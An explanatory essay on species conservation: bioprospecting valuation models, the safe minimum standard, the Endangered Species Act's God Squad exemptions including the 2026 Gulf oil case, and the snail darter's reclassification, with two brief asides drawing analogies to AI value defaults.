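In most cases the harm is small or unknown, and the dispute is about how large the benefit might be. Drug discovery is the best place to study this because economists can measure companies' costs and revenues.

In the early 1990s the American drug company Merck paid Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute (INBio) a million dollars up front and promised royalties in exchange for access to its collections. INBio's director speculated that such deals would soon bring in more than the country's coffee exports, then worth $300 million a year. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services*, the economist David Simpson recalls thinking this reasoning was flawed. If millions of undiscovered species might hold the next great drug, researchers had millions of places to look, so no single place was worth much.

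Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, turned this into a calculation. A company that wants a new drug tests species one after another and stops when it finds one that works. One more species matters only if all the others have failed, so its value is

value = (searches, discounted) × (expected profit from testing it) × (chance that all the others fail)

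The calculation uses 250,000 plant species and assumes that each has the same chance of success. A success is worth $450 million and a test costs $3,600. There are about 10.5 searches a year, which at a discount rate of 10% are worth as much as 105 searches today. With a one in 83,333 chance of success, the expected profit from testing a species is $5,400 − $3,600 = $1,800. A species adds value only when all the others fail, which happens in about 5% of searches, so it is worth about 105 × $1,800 × 5%, or roughly $9,400.

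This figure is an upper bound, because Simpson and colleagues picked the chance of success that maximizes it. They warned that slightly different assumptions lower it drastically, and repeating the calculation with other chances of success shows why.

| Chance that a species works | Expected successes among 250,000 | Value of one more species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 125,000 | 2 | $0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | about $7,800 |
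| 1 in 83,333 | 3 | about $9,400 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 5 | about $3,800 |
| 1 in 25,000 | 10 | about $69 |

Testing doesn't pay when successes are so rare that any given species is unlikely to hold one, and when they are common, the company will almost certainly find one elsewhere. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* describes the same dilemma. Economists call a lead redundant when another would serve instead. According to Simpson's essay, chemists routinely check whether a promising find is a compound they already know.

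The calculation also gives a value for land, because a larger area holds more species. Even in the places richest in species, one more hectare was worth less than $21 to drug research, a sum that would rarely stop anyone from clearing it.

### Does knowing where to look change the answer?

In *Valuing Research Leads* (2000), Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small, at Berkeley, argued that Simpson and his co-authors got such small numbers because they modelled research as brute-force testing, while real scientists use what they know to decide where to start. A promising site is worth more, because testing it first may save the cost of many other tests. Rausser and Small estimated that a hectare in the most promising region was worth about $9,000.

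The EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*, from a project that the US Environmental Protection Agency funded, gives the formula for what a site adds to a search. For site number n it is

v = a × [p × (R − V) − c]

Here a is the chance that the search reaches that site, p is the chance that the site yields a success, R is the value of a success, c is the cost of a test, and V is the company's expected value from the remaining sites if this one fails.

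Suppose there are three sites, a success is worth 100 and a test costs 1. The first site has a 30% chance of success and the others 10% each. The company tests the best site first, and the three together are worth 41. Losing the best site would reduce that value by 23.9, and losing either of the others would reduce it by 5.7. If researchers couldn't tell the sites apart and gave each a one-in-six chance, losing any one would reduce the value by 10.9.

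Knowledge therefore more than doubles the value of the good site and roughly halves the value of the others. This is a problem for conservationists who cite ignorance as a reason to protect a site. In this model, a site has a high value because scientists know something about it, and a site they know nothing about has a lower value than it would if they knew nothing about any site.

In 2006 the economists Christopher Costello and Michael Ward studied why two similar models had given values hundreds of times apart. They traced most of the gap to the numbers each team had used, and much less to the order of testing. Using figures from the literature, species databases, government reports and interviews with laboratories, they concluded that drug research was unlikely to give companies much reason to pay for conservation. In his essay, Simpson says that their work found a serious error in his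 critics' calculations and largely confirmed his own. He has a stake in the dispute, but Costello and Ward do support him on the main point.

Later events also supported his view. The same essay reports that Merck gave away its Costa Rican collections in 2011, and that by 2013 INBio was asking the public for donations to meet its payroll. Other large companies gave up similar ventures. But political disputes helped to end some of these projects, which weakens the evidence. Indigenous groups in the Mexican state of Chiapas, for example, said they had never agreed to the collection of samples there, and the venture closed three years into its five-year plan. Meanwhile, the IPBES assessment found that drug discovery from natural sources has increased, so companies' lack of interest in paying for forests doesn't show that forests contain nothing more of value.

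The estimates also measure only what a company would pay. A patient whose life a drug saves may value it far above its price, and other companies may learn from the discovery. Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, noted that most earlier estimates did not count the full benefit to society. Counting it would raise the values, perhaps by a lot, but an extra species would still be redundant whenever another one could supply the same drug.

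### The last species and all of them

Water is essential to life and diamonds aren't, yet a diamond costs far more than a glass of water. Economists explain this by distinguishing the value of the whole supply from the value of one more unit. Water is cheap because it is plentiful, and its low price doesn't mean the world could do without it.

The same applies to species. With the most favourable chance of success in the calculation above, the 250,000 plants together are worth about $15 billion to drug research, or $60,000 each on average. One more species is worth only $9,400, because the others can usually replace it. That figure holds only while the others survive. If 225,000 of the plants disappeared, the remaining 25,000 would be worth about $4 billion in total, and each further loss would cost about $140,000.

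An official who considers one species at a time, and always values it at $9,400, would put the loss of those 225,000 plant species at $2.1 billion. The actual loss would be nearly $11 billion, about five times as much, even though each decision would look reasonable on its own. She could avoid this error by updating the value after every extinction, but officials in different countries are making these decisions at the same time, each assuming that everyone else's plants will survive.

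Unknown future value is a weak reason to keep a typical species but a much stronger reason to keep species in general, so it supports limiting the total number of losses better than it supports saving a particular beetle. The reason gets stronger as the number of substitutes falls, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Ten similar marshes can replace each other for almost any purpose people may think of later, but the last marsh has no replacement for purposes that only a marsh can serve.

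### Paying for genetic sequences

Merck's contract covered physical samples. The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty that came into force in 2014, lets countries require a permit and a share of the benefits when foreigners use such samples. But researchers now often work from DNA sequences in free public databases, without visiting the country where the organism lives. Governments call these records digital sequence information, and many poorer countries argued that companies were using them to avoid paying.

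In 2022 the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to set up a common system for sharing the benefits of genetic sequence data. They settled how it would work at a conference in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, and the Cali Fund opened in February 2025. Large companies in industries that use the data, such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, are supposed to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. At least half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

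The design avoids the problem that made the Costa Rican deal fail. A company pays a share of its income for the whole collection, where the large value lies, so it doesn't have to value any one species or decide which country supplied the crucial sequence. The rates were negotiated, though, not based on an estimate of the collection's value.

But payment is voluntary unless a country writes it into law, and a company that pays nothing can still use the databases. The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, has never joined the convention. The fund's first contribution, in 2025, was reportedly $1,000. The convention's members are due to meet again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026.

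If biologists have sequenced a species' genome, chemists may be able to make some of its proteins after it dies out, so part of its option value survives, but the rest is lost. A sequence doesn't record how an animal behaves or what depends on it, and a chemist who wants to make a complex molecule such as taxol also needs to know which genes produce it and how they work together. Biologists have sequenced the full genomes of only a small fraction of known species, and they can't sequence species they haven't found.

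## What rules have laws used instead of a calculation?

In the drug-research model, one more plant species is worth anywhere from nothing to about $9,400. That range is little help to an official who must decide this year whether to permit a dam. Under Ciriacy-Wantrup's safe minimum standard, she only has to judge whether the species costs too much to keep.

### A default with an escape clause

In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, Bishop (1978) gave the safe minimum standard the exception that most later writers use, which lets a species die out if the social costs of saving it are unacceptably large. Cost-benefit analysis would let a species die out if the project that threatens it were worth even slightly more than the species. The standard protects the species by default, and anyone who wants to let it die out has to show that saving it costs too much. Those costs are easier to estimate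 than the benefits. They include patrols against poachers, lost timber or electricity, and livestock eaten by wolves.

Suppose moving a road to save a plant would cost $12 million, and an analyst's best guess is that the plant is worth $10 million. Under cost-benefit analysis, the government would build the road over the plant. Under the standard, it would move the road, because a country can easily afford $12 million. If moving the road cost $12 billion, the government might reasonably let the plant die out. Nobody has a formula for the point between those sums at which the answer changes. Bishop thought it depended on how to share burdens between generations.

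In *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, Bishop and Scott call the safe minimum standard a "soft constraint". Economists can assume that no species will go extinct, work out what that would cost people now, and let the public decide whether to pay. Bishop and Scott cite Alan Randall and Michael Farmer, who wanted to stop people from routinely giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of beef. They would let a society relax the constraint only after a serious inquiry.

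Bishop and Scott also draw on American trust law, under which a trustee should take fewer risks with other people's money than she might take with her own. In 1950 Pennsylvania's highest court described preserving the assets as a trustee's primary duty. If people today hold nature in trust for later generations, they should be cautious too. But a trustee can sell one asset and buy another, and most American states now judge her by the whole portfolio. The comparison therefore supports keeping the total stock of species more strongly than keeping each one.

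### Two games with opposite answers

Ciriacy-Wantrup compared the safe minimum standard to the best strategy in a game against nature. A player who doesn't know the odds picks the choice whose worst possible result is least bad, which economists call the minimax rule. Bishop built his 1978 argument on this rule, but Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, found that it leads to opposite choices in two equally plausible games.

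An invented example shows how this can happen. Keeping a species costs 2, and an uncured disease costs 100. In one game, the players know the species contains a cure but not whether the disease will ever arrive. In the other, they know the disease is already here but not whether the species contains a cure.

| What is unknown | Choice | Loss if yes | Loss if no | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
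| Will the disease arrive? | Keep the species | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Let it go | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Does the species contain a cure? | Keep the species | 2 | 102 | 102 |
| | Let it go | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the disease may arrive, the player should keep the species, because she could otherwise lose 100. If the disease is already here, she should let the species go, because at worst she would pay to keep it and get no cure. The Pacific yew belongs to this second game, since women were already dying of ovarian cancer when Barclay took his sample. So do most arguments about undiscovered drugs. Ready and Bishop concluded that the standard is intuitively appealing but that game theory can't justify it.

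Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, disagreed and argued that game theory can justify the standard consistently. One way to get a consistent answer is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between a player's loss and the smallest loss she could have had. In both games, letting the species go can cause a regret of 98, while keeping it causes a regret of at most 2, so she should keep it. But by this rule she should also keep any species that costs less than 50, even if the chance of a cure were one in a billion.

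Bishop and Scott accept that the minimax rule is too pessimistic, since nature isn't trying to hurt anyone. Taken literally, it would require saving a species even if that cost only one dollar less than the worst loss anybody could imagine. They still distrust probabilities, because the figures can depend on how an analyst describes the outcomes. In their example, a dam may cool a river so much that a fish can't spawn. If the analyst lists two outcomes, extinction and survival, and has no reason to think either more likely, she gives extinction a probability of one half. If she splits survival into two outcomes, one where the water stays warm enough and one where the fish finds a new habitat downstream, extinction gets one third, though she has no more evidence than before.

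They use the word "nescience" for a state in which people know neither the odds nor all the things that could happen. They recommend the standard as a rule of thumb for that state, but admit that they have described the problem without solving it. A rule of thumb doesn't need game theory behind it, but somebody has to judge when the cost is too high, and the standard leaves that judgment to the political process.

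### The snail darter and the dam

Section 7 of the US Endangered Species Act of 1973 required every federal agency to make sure that nothing it authorised, funded or carried out would jeopardise the survival of a listed species. According to Mondaq (2026), which publishes law firms' notes, the original section gave agencies no way to go ahead with an action that would do so.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, had been building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River since 1967. In 1973 the zoologist David Etnier found the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the river. The government listed it as endangered in 1975. The only known population lived in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. Opponents of the dam sued, and their case, TVA v. Hill, reached the Supreme Court when the dam was more than 80% complete.

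In June 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Endangered Species Act prohibited the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) from filling the reservoir behind its Tellico Dam. TVA had argued that the Act couldn't apply to a project so far along, and that Congress had kept funding the dam while knowing about the snail darter, the small fish it threatened. The Court found no such exception in section 7 of the Act. Chief Justice Warren Burger concluded that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost".

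Burger took the word "incalculable" from a House committee's report on the bill. The committee described species as potential resources that might hold "answers to questions which we have not yet learned to ask". Its example was a chemical that regulates human ovulation. Researchers had found it in a common plant and might never have thought of making it if the plant had disappeared. Burger accepted that the public might lose far more money than the fish seemed to be worth. But he wrote that a court could hardly balance even $100 million against a value that Congress had called incalculable, and that courts had no authority to try.

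"Incalculable" can mean that nobody can work out a value, or that the value is greater than any sum of money. The committee's reasons support only the first meaning, since a species with unknown uses may have none. The Court didn't have to choose between the two meanings because it ruled on who may do the weighing, and found that Congress had already done it for every species at once.

Justice Lewis Powell thought it absurd to abandon a nearly finished dam and predicted in his dissent that Congress would amend the Act, which it did within five months.

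### An exit with four conditions

The 1978 amendments created the Endangered Species Committee, which can exempt an action from section 7. Its members are six senior federal officials, chaired by the Secretary of the Interior, and a representative of the affected states. People call it the God Squad because it can let a species die out. A federal agency, a state governor or an applicant for a federal permit can ask for an exemption, but only after government biologists have found that the action would jeopardise a species or destroy its critical habitat, the area the government has identified as essential to it. At least five members must vote in favour, after a hearing, and they must find all of the following:

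- There is no reasonable and prudent alternative to the action.
- Its benefits clearly outweigh those of alternatives that would conserve the species, and it is in the public interest.
- It has regional or national significance.
- Nobody has made an irreversible commitment of resources to it that the Act prohibits while the biologists are still consulting.

The committee must also require measures to reduce the damage, such as breeding the species in captivity or buying habitat. In effect, Congress turned an absolute rule into a safe minimum standard with written conditions for exemption. The last finding is meant to stop an agency from using money already spent as a reason to finish a project, as it could at Tellico.

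Congress told the committee to consider Tellico first, and in January 1979 the members unanimously refused an exemption. Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economic adviser, observed that the dam's benefits wouldn't cover even the cost of finishing it. The darter's supporters had already won in the Court, which refused to do such a calculation, and they won again when officials did one. Protecting the fish had forced officials to look more closely at a project that had gone ahead for a decade on poor figures, which is the kind of inquiry Randall and Farmer wanted the standard to trigger.

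EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter* recounts that Senator Howard Baker and other Tennessee lawmakers then bypassed the committee by getting Congress to exempt the dam in a 1979 spending bill. TVA filled the reservoir that November. Biologists had moved some of the darters to other rivers, where they survived, though scientists have since reconsidered how to classify the fish.

Any legislature can override its own default this way, but this one had to do so in public and for a named dam. Most later projects never reached that stage. In 1992 the committee exempted 13 of 44 timber sales in Oregon that threatened the northern spotted owl, but the government withdrew its request for the exemptions after a court challenge.

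### The national-security route

Under section 7(j) of the Act, the committee "shall" also grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it "necessary for reasons of national security". According to Mondaq's note, this route has no set process. The Secretary doesn't have to show that there is no alternative or that the benefits outweigh the loss.

Nobody used the Endangered Species Act's national security exemption for almost fifty years. In March 2026, during a war with Iran that had pushed up energy prices, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for an exemption for all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026), from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, explains that he based his national security finding on lawsuits by environmental groups, which he said had created uncertainty that threatened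 military operations and readiness.

The Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf, is the species most at risk. About 50 remain, according to WTOP's *Judge won’t block meeting that could exempt Gulf drilling* (2026). In 2020 government biologists concluded that the oil and gas programme would jeopardise the whale unless companies changed how they operated. A federal judge threw out that analysis in 2024 because, among other faults, it underestimated the risk of another spill like Deepwater Horizon. The biologists issued a new analysis in May 2025, and environmental groups challenged it the same day.

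On 31 March 2026 the committee voted unanimously for the exemption. It was the first in more than thirty years and the first anyone had sought on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). Several members said the law gave them no choice.

| | Ordinary route | National-security route |
|---|---|---|
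| Who can start it | An agency, governor or permit applicant | The Secretary of Defense |
| When | After biologists find that a species is in jeopardy | At any time |
| What someone must show | Four findings, after a hearing | That the exemption is necessary for national security |
| The committee's role | Five of seven members must agree | It must grant the exemption |
| Measures to reduce harm | Required | In dispute |

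The exemption therefore depends almost entirely on the word "necessary", and the official who wants it also decides whether it is necessary. *Judicial Review of the Hegseth Gambit* (2026), on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that his reasons go beyond what Congress meant, because if effects on energy supply and the economy count as national security, so does almost anything. It also argues that the danger is remote, because it would arise only if a future lawsuit succeeded, a court then interfered with oil production, and the military suffered as a result. A defender of the exemption can answer that Congress chose the word "shall" and gave the judgement to the official responsible for defence. Courts usually hesitate to second-guess such officials, and oil supply does matter in a war.

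Those arguments would help a court decide whether the exemption was lawful, but the courts have so far ruled on other questions.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Judge Rudolph Contreras refused to block the meeting, and afterwards environmental groups asked the federal district court in Washington to cancel the exemption. But the Act requires challenges to the committee's decisions to be filed in a court of appeals within 90 days. NRDC (2026), one of the groups, argued that this rule applied only to ordinary exemptions, which require hearings and findings, and that the case belonged in a district court because the committee had skipped both.

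The district court disagreed and dismissed three of the groups' cases because only an appeals court could hear them, according to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 1 December. The groups had 60 days to appeal. They had also petitioned the appeals courts directly, and the courts combined the petitions in the Fifth Circuit, but the groups had withdrawn theirs. If they can't revive their case, the 90-day limit may prevent any court from deciding whether the exemption was necessary.

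The oil and gas companies' petitions are the only challenge still pending in the Fifth Circuit, and the companies want fewer conditions on the exemption. The committee's order in the Federal Register (2026) refers to measures for reducing harm to wildlife that earlier consultations had described. The companies want the court to decide whether the committee can impose such measures as a condition of an exemption. The judges were due to hear arguments on 6 January 2027.

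The exemption also ended a separate case about the whale. A Maryland judge dismissed the challenge to the 2025 analysis in June, finding nothing left to decide because the exemption had removed the need for any analysis (Mondaq, *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision*, 2026).

### Changing what the rule protects

In July 2026 the administration also changed several regulations that determine how much the Act protects when no exemption is granted. The Act forbids people to "harm" endangered animals but doesn't define the word. For decades the regulations had counted destroying habitat as harm if it killed or injured animals, for example by leaving them nowhere to breed. The Supreme Court upheld that definition in 1995.

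The government has now withdrawn its regulatory definition of "harm" under the Endangered Species Act, adopting the view in Justice Antonin Scalia's 1995 dissent. National Law Review's *FWS and NMFS Rescind Endangered Species Act Regulatory Definition of 'Harm'* (2026) explains that officials relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision telling judges to find the single best reading of a statute rather than defer to an agency's. Under the new reading, a landowner may need no permit to fell trees where a protected owl nests if the birds are away. The change was due to take effect in mid-September. Federal agencies must still avoid jeopardising species under section 7, according to National Law Review's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA "Harm" Definition* (2026).

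Not a word of the Act changed. The officials who apply it chose another reading, which affects every owl and every landowner, and they needed no finding about costs or alternatives to do so. (In an AI system's case, by inference, this would be a new value interpretation of an unchanged goal. A careful procedure for exceptions wouldn't catch it.)

A second July rule ended the automatic protections that the Fish and Wildlife Service used to give newly listed threatened species. Under the old system, officials could write a special rule if a species needed something different. Now a species gets those protections only when officials write a rule for it. When the government proposed the change, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration revives rollbacks of species protections from first term* (2025) reported environmentalists' warnings that monarch butterflies and Florida manatees could wait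 years for protection. Supporters replied that the automatic protections discouraged landowners and states from helping species recover.

Both sides could be right, and a species-by-species rule written promptly might be better than a uniform one. But officials often run late. If they take three years to write the rule, the old default protects the species in the meantime and the new one doesn't, although officials know the same things about the species in both cases. The choice of default therefore determines who is harmed by the delay.

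A third rule concerns critical habitat, where the Act already let officials consider economic costs. Under the 2025 proposal, they would have to weigh potential economic impacts when they map it. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, says in *Trump Administration Guts Protections for Threatened Wildlife, Critical Habitat* (2026) that the final version will let companies limit what the government designates.

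### One project or all of them

An ordinary exemption from the Act applies to a particular action, such as one dam or a set of timber sales, but the Gulf exemption covers an entire industry across the Gulf. Weighing gains and losses on that scale can lead officials to allow harm they could have avoided. Suppose there are ten drilling projects, each worth 10. Nine are harmless, but one crosses the whale's feeding grounds and would cause a loss of 60. An official who considers the ten together finds a benefit of 100 and a loss of 60, so she exempts them all for a net gain of 40. If she considers them separately, she allows nine and stops the tenth, for a gain of 90.

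Considering projects separately can also go wrong, for the same reason that pricing plant species one at a time does. Suppose instead that each project alone would disturb the whales slightly, a loss of 2, but that all ten together would wipe them out, a loss of 200. Each project would pass on its own, but together they would produce a net loss of 100. The 2020 analysis of the Gulf avoided that error by adding up the effects of the whole oil and gas programme. It makes sense to assess the harm from all the projects together and then grant exemptions one at a time. The national-security route let the government lift the protection for every project at once without adding up the harm.

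The Gulf exemption also reduces what officials will learn. Under section 7, agencies consult biologists to find out what a project would do to a species before they approve it. According to Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act ‘God Squad’ Exempts Offshore Oil And Gas Operations* (2026), agencies no longer have to do this for Gulf oil and gas. Skipping consultation avoids a delay, but it also loses much of the information that would have made the delay worthwhile. Officials who might later want to reconsider the exemption will have less information, and perhaps fewer than 50 whales will be left.

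(By inference, a developer who gives an AI system a default against irreversible actions, as some do in written guidance, faces the same choices. It has to say who can lift the default and on what evidence, and whether permission for one action covers others like it.)

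## What happens when scientists redraw a protected species?

Everyone agreed on what a Rice's whale was when officials exempted the Gulf's oil companies, but the classification of a protected animal can change. The Endangered Species Act protects listed animals and plants, mostly by species name, and biologists revise those names as they learn more. In January 2025, a team led from Yale University concluded that the snail darter, the fish that had held up the Tellico Dam, was not a distinct species.

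### How the snail darter lost its name

In 2015 the biologist Jeffrey Simmons thought he saw a snail darter in a creek near the Mississippi-Alabama border, far from the fish's known range. Smithsonian magazine's *A Tiny, ‘Endangered’ Fish Delayed a Dam's Construction in the 1970s* reports that his find led Ava Ghezelayagh, Thomas Near and others to re-examine the species. Near's laboratory compared its mitochondrial DNA with that of other darters. Some snail darters had sequences identical to those of some stargazing darters, a species that lives about 600 miles away. Yale Scientific's *Little Fish, Big Dam* reports that Near had never seen such a match before.

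The match alone didn't settle the question, because separate species that occasionally interbreed can share mitochondrial DNA. The two fish also live too far apart for anyone to observe whether they would interbreed in the wild. Isolated populations always differ a little, so biologists have to decide how much difference makes two species.

Ghezelayagh and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon*, used other darters to judge whether the snail darter is a separate species. They compared it with the stargazing darter, then made the same comparisons within twelve other sets of closely related darters, nearly all of them accepted as separate species. The snail darter would count as its own species if it differed from the stargazing darter about as much as the fish in those sets differed from each other.

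For the genetic comparison they used short stretches of DNA from across the genome. One of their measures, the genealogical divergence index, is the probability that two copies of a gene from the same population share an ancestor more recent than the split between the populations:

index = 1 − e^(−2τ/θ)

Here τ is the time since the split, measured in mutations, and θ is the genetic diversity of the population, which is greater in large populations. Biologists commonly read an index below about 0.2 as one species and above about 0.7 as two. With invented figures, if τ is 0.0005 and θ is 0.001, the index is 0.63. With the same τ and a θ of 0.005, the index is only 0.18. A population that has always been small can therefore look more like a separate species than a large one that split off just as long ago.

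The team also counted scales and fin rays on preserved fish and combined the counts into a single measure of the physical difference between snail darters and stargazing darters. Jabberwocking's blog post *Did the snail darter never really exist?* puts this difference at 0.15, compared with 0.31 and 0.34 for two pairs of accepted species. Legal Planet's *What is a species?* reports that the genetic distance was also much smaller than between any of the other darter species.

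Ghezelayagh and colleagues concluded that the snail darter is a population of the stargazing darter, which zoologists described in 1886. Under the rules for naming animals, the older name takes precedence. Reference lists take time to update, and GBIF's *Percina tanasi Etnier, 1976*, an entry in a global species database, still listed the snail darter as an accepted species in July 2026.

Comparing the snail darter with other darters tests whether biologists have classified it consistently. It can't show whether they drew the lines between the other species in the right place, or whether a difference too small to define a species is also too small to be worth conserving. Legal Planet points out that society may want a different cutoff for deciding what to protect.

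### The dispute over the original description

Near suspects that the dam influenced the original classification. *"There Is, Technically, No Snail Darter"* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes him as saying that the early researchers "squinted their eyes a bit". He called the fish probably the most famous case of a "conservation species concept", in which people decide that a species is distinct because of the consequences for conservation. David Etnier, who found the fish, reportedly told a local that it might save his farm. The government had already listed the darter when Etnier (1976) published the formal description in *Percina (Imostoma) tanasi, a new percid fish from the Little Tennessee River*.

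Etnier's defenders reply that he did careful work with the methods he had. His description named the stargazing darter as the fish's closest relative and listed the differences, including shorter paired fins, a stouter body and wider dark saddles across the back. The Center for Biological Diversity (2025) says that a dozen fish specialists supported his conclusion and that a Smithsonian Institution panel reviewed it and agreed. The Center campaigns for the Act, but it also reports that Edward Raney, a Cornell ichthyologist whom the TVA had hired to support the dam, didn't dispute that the fish was a valid species.

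That counts heavily against the charge of invention. Etnier's wish to stop the dam may have made him readier to see a new species, but it can't explain why the dam's own expert agreed. Ghezelayagh and colleagues themselves wrote that nobody had questioned the fish's distinctiveness since 1976. Senator Tom Cotton nevertheless went further than Near and told a confirmation hearing that a zoologist had basically made up the species to halt the dam, as Montana Public Radio's *The Darter and the … Other Darter* recounts.

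The Volokh Conspiracy post blames the law more than the zoologist. Because a listing triggers heavy restrictions, people who disagree about a dam have a reason to fight over how a fish is classified instead of whether the dam is worth building. This seems right, and the law can tempt people to merge species as well as split them. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who argued the darter's case, called Near's team "lumpers", who merge species, and said that lumping is a great way to cut back on the Act. Near answered that most of his team's work had split species. He had hesitated to publish because the finding would damage the reputation of his mentor, Etnier. After he published, conservationists attacked him online.

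By then the finding could no longer affect the fish's protection. Surveyors had found darters in several more streams, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had taken the fish off the federal list in 2022 because it had recovered (*Removal of the Snail Darter From the Federal List*, 2022).

### Protection without a species name

Even in the 1970s, the darter would not necessarily have lost its protection if it had lost its status as a separate species. The Act's definition of "species" in the U.S. Code includes any subspecies of animal or plant, and any "distinct population segment" of a vertebrate. The grizzly bear, for example, is a subspecies of the brown bear. About 75% of listings were full species, 20% were subspecies and 5% were population segments, according to an older count in High Country News.

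Biologists rarely use the legal term "distinct population segment," so the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service had to define it. Their *Policy Regarding the Recognition of Distinct Vertebrate Population Segments* (1996) set three tests. The last column of the table applies them to the snail darter of 1975. Those entries are inferred, because the government listed the fish as a full species and never needed the tests.

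| Test | What it requires | The snail darter in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Discreteness | Marked separation from other populations, or an international border that matters | Passes, about 600 miles from the stargazing darter |
| Significance | Importance to the species, such as filling a large part of its range or having very different genes | Arguable |
| Status | In danger when judged as if it were a species | Passes, since the only known population lived where the reservoir would be |

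Plater says the fish is very clearly a population segment because it lives so far from the others, but distance satisfies only the first test. On the second, he could argue that losing the darter would have left the Tennessee River system without the species. The new genetic evidence would weaken his case, though, because it shows how little the fish differs from the others. Ghezelayagh and colleagues said it wasn't clear whether the darter would qualify as a subspecies or a population segment.

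The Center objects that they applied the wrong law. In 1975 the Act still had its original definition, which covered any group of fish or wildlife of the same species "in common spatial arrangement that interbreed when mature". It didn't mention distinctness, and Congress didn't adopt the narrower wording until 1978. The Center adds that officials could have listed the stargazing darter because of the threat to a significant portion of its range. On these readings, the Supreme Court could have reached the same result even if the snail darter had not been considered a separate species.

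Population segments are a limited fallback. Congress told the agencies to recognise them sparingly, and by 1996 they had done so for only about 30 of more than 300 listed native vertebrates. Plants and invertebrates can't qualify. The agencies admitted that this was inconsistent but said the Act left them no choice. Population segments can also lose their place on the list. In February 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service removed two segments of the lesser prairie-chicken, a grouse of the southern plains, because of a court order, according to its *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2026).

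Under rules for the U.S. Endangered Species Act, officials have been able to delist an animal if information that emerged after its listing shows that it doesn't meet the Act's definition of a species. In November 2025 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2025) proposed dropping the requirement that the information be new. Officials would still have to use the best available data, but they could delist an animal by reinterpreting the evidence they had when they listed it.

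### Splits and unsettled identities

Scientists also divide protected species. Portnoy, Bretzing-Tungate and colleagues (2025), in *A total evidence approach justifies taxonomic splitting of the endangered Pecos gambusia*, argued that this small desert fish is three species. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9,000 fish live in one spring, 900 in another and 100 in a third. Losing the fish in the smallest spring would eliminate 1% of a single species, but an entire species if each spring has its own. The split strengthens the case for protecting the smallest spring, even though the fish in it haven't changed.

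A species can keep its legal protection when scientists split it. The Center gives the examples of least terns and clapper rails, birds that officials had listed as single entities. When scientists divided each into several species, all the new species stayed protected. Carrying protection over is easy here because the new species together include exactly the same animals as the old category. It is harder in a merger because the new category also includes animals that nobody meant to protect.

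Either change would have little effect on plans that use phylogenetic diversity instead of species counts. Suppose biologists split a species with a branch of 10 million years into two that separated 100,000 years ago. The number of species doubles, but the total branch length rises only to 10.1 million years. This is an inference from how Faith's measure of phylogenetic diversity works. Protection based on measured differences changes gradually as estimates change, whereas a single paper can end protection that depends on a species' name.

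Sometimes scientists can't agree whether the species exists. A snail from part of the Snake River in Idaho, *Physella natricina*, was added to the federal list of protected species shortly after a zoologist described it. *Molecular species delimitation refines the taxonomy of native and nonnative physinine snails* describes how a later team examined thousands of snails from the river and concluded that they all belonged to *Physella acuta*, which biologists then thought had come from Europe. Another team replied that the protected snail was distinct in both body and genes, and that the rest belonged to a third species, *Physella gyrina*. Biologists have since found that *acuta* is native to North America.

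The Act was protecting a common snail that has invaded much of the world if the first team was right, and a rare one if the second was. Because the snail is an invertebrate, officials couldn't have kept it on the list as a population segment, so its protection depended much more on the outcome than a fish's would have.

More data may resolve such a dispute, but only if scientists agree on what the data should show. Legal Planet describes a study from about two decades ago that found a protected subspecies of mouse in Colorado and Wyoming too similar to its relatives to deserve listing. That conclusion depended on how well the samples represented each population and on how much people value genetic variation. Scientists can improve the samples, but it isn't up to them alone to decide how much genetic variation matters.

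### Three responses to a dissolved category

If Near's evidence had reached the Supreme Court before it ruled on the dam in 1978, officials could have dropped the darter's protection, transferred that protection to the nearest surviving category, or asked what the protection had been for.

Dropping the fish's protection would have been simple, because the stargazing darter as a whole was not considered endangered. The TVA could have filled the reservoir at once. According to the Center, officials have removed 21 species from the list because the listed animal or plant turned out to be an invalid species or part of a more common one. Removal is right if the only reason for protecting something was a mistaken belief that it was unique. But the finding would not have changed the darters in the Little Tennessee River, and anyone with another reason to keep them would still have had it.

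Officials could have moved the protection to either of two nearby categories, the whole stargazing darter species or its Tennessee population alone. The Center says the species has five separate populations, from the Wabash River to the lower Mississippi. Protecting all of them would have put new restrictions on rivers that had nothing to do with the dam, for a fish that was mostly doing well. Protecting only the Tennessee population would have stopped the dam and affected nobody else, so it is closer to what the original listing did. By the wording of the classification, though, the whole species is the natural successor, since the snail darter's scientific name is now a synonym of the stargazing darter's. Officials who wanted to "keep the same protection" would have had to choose between keeping the same name and keeping the same effect.

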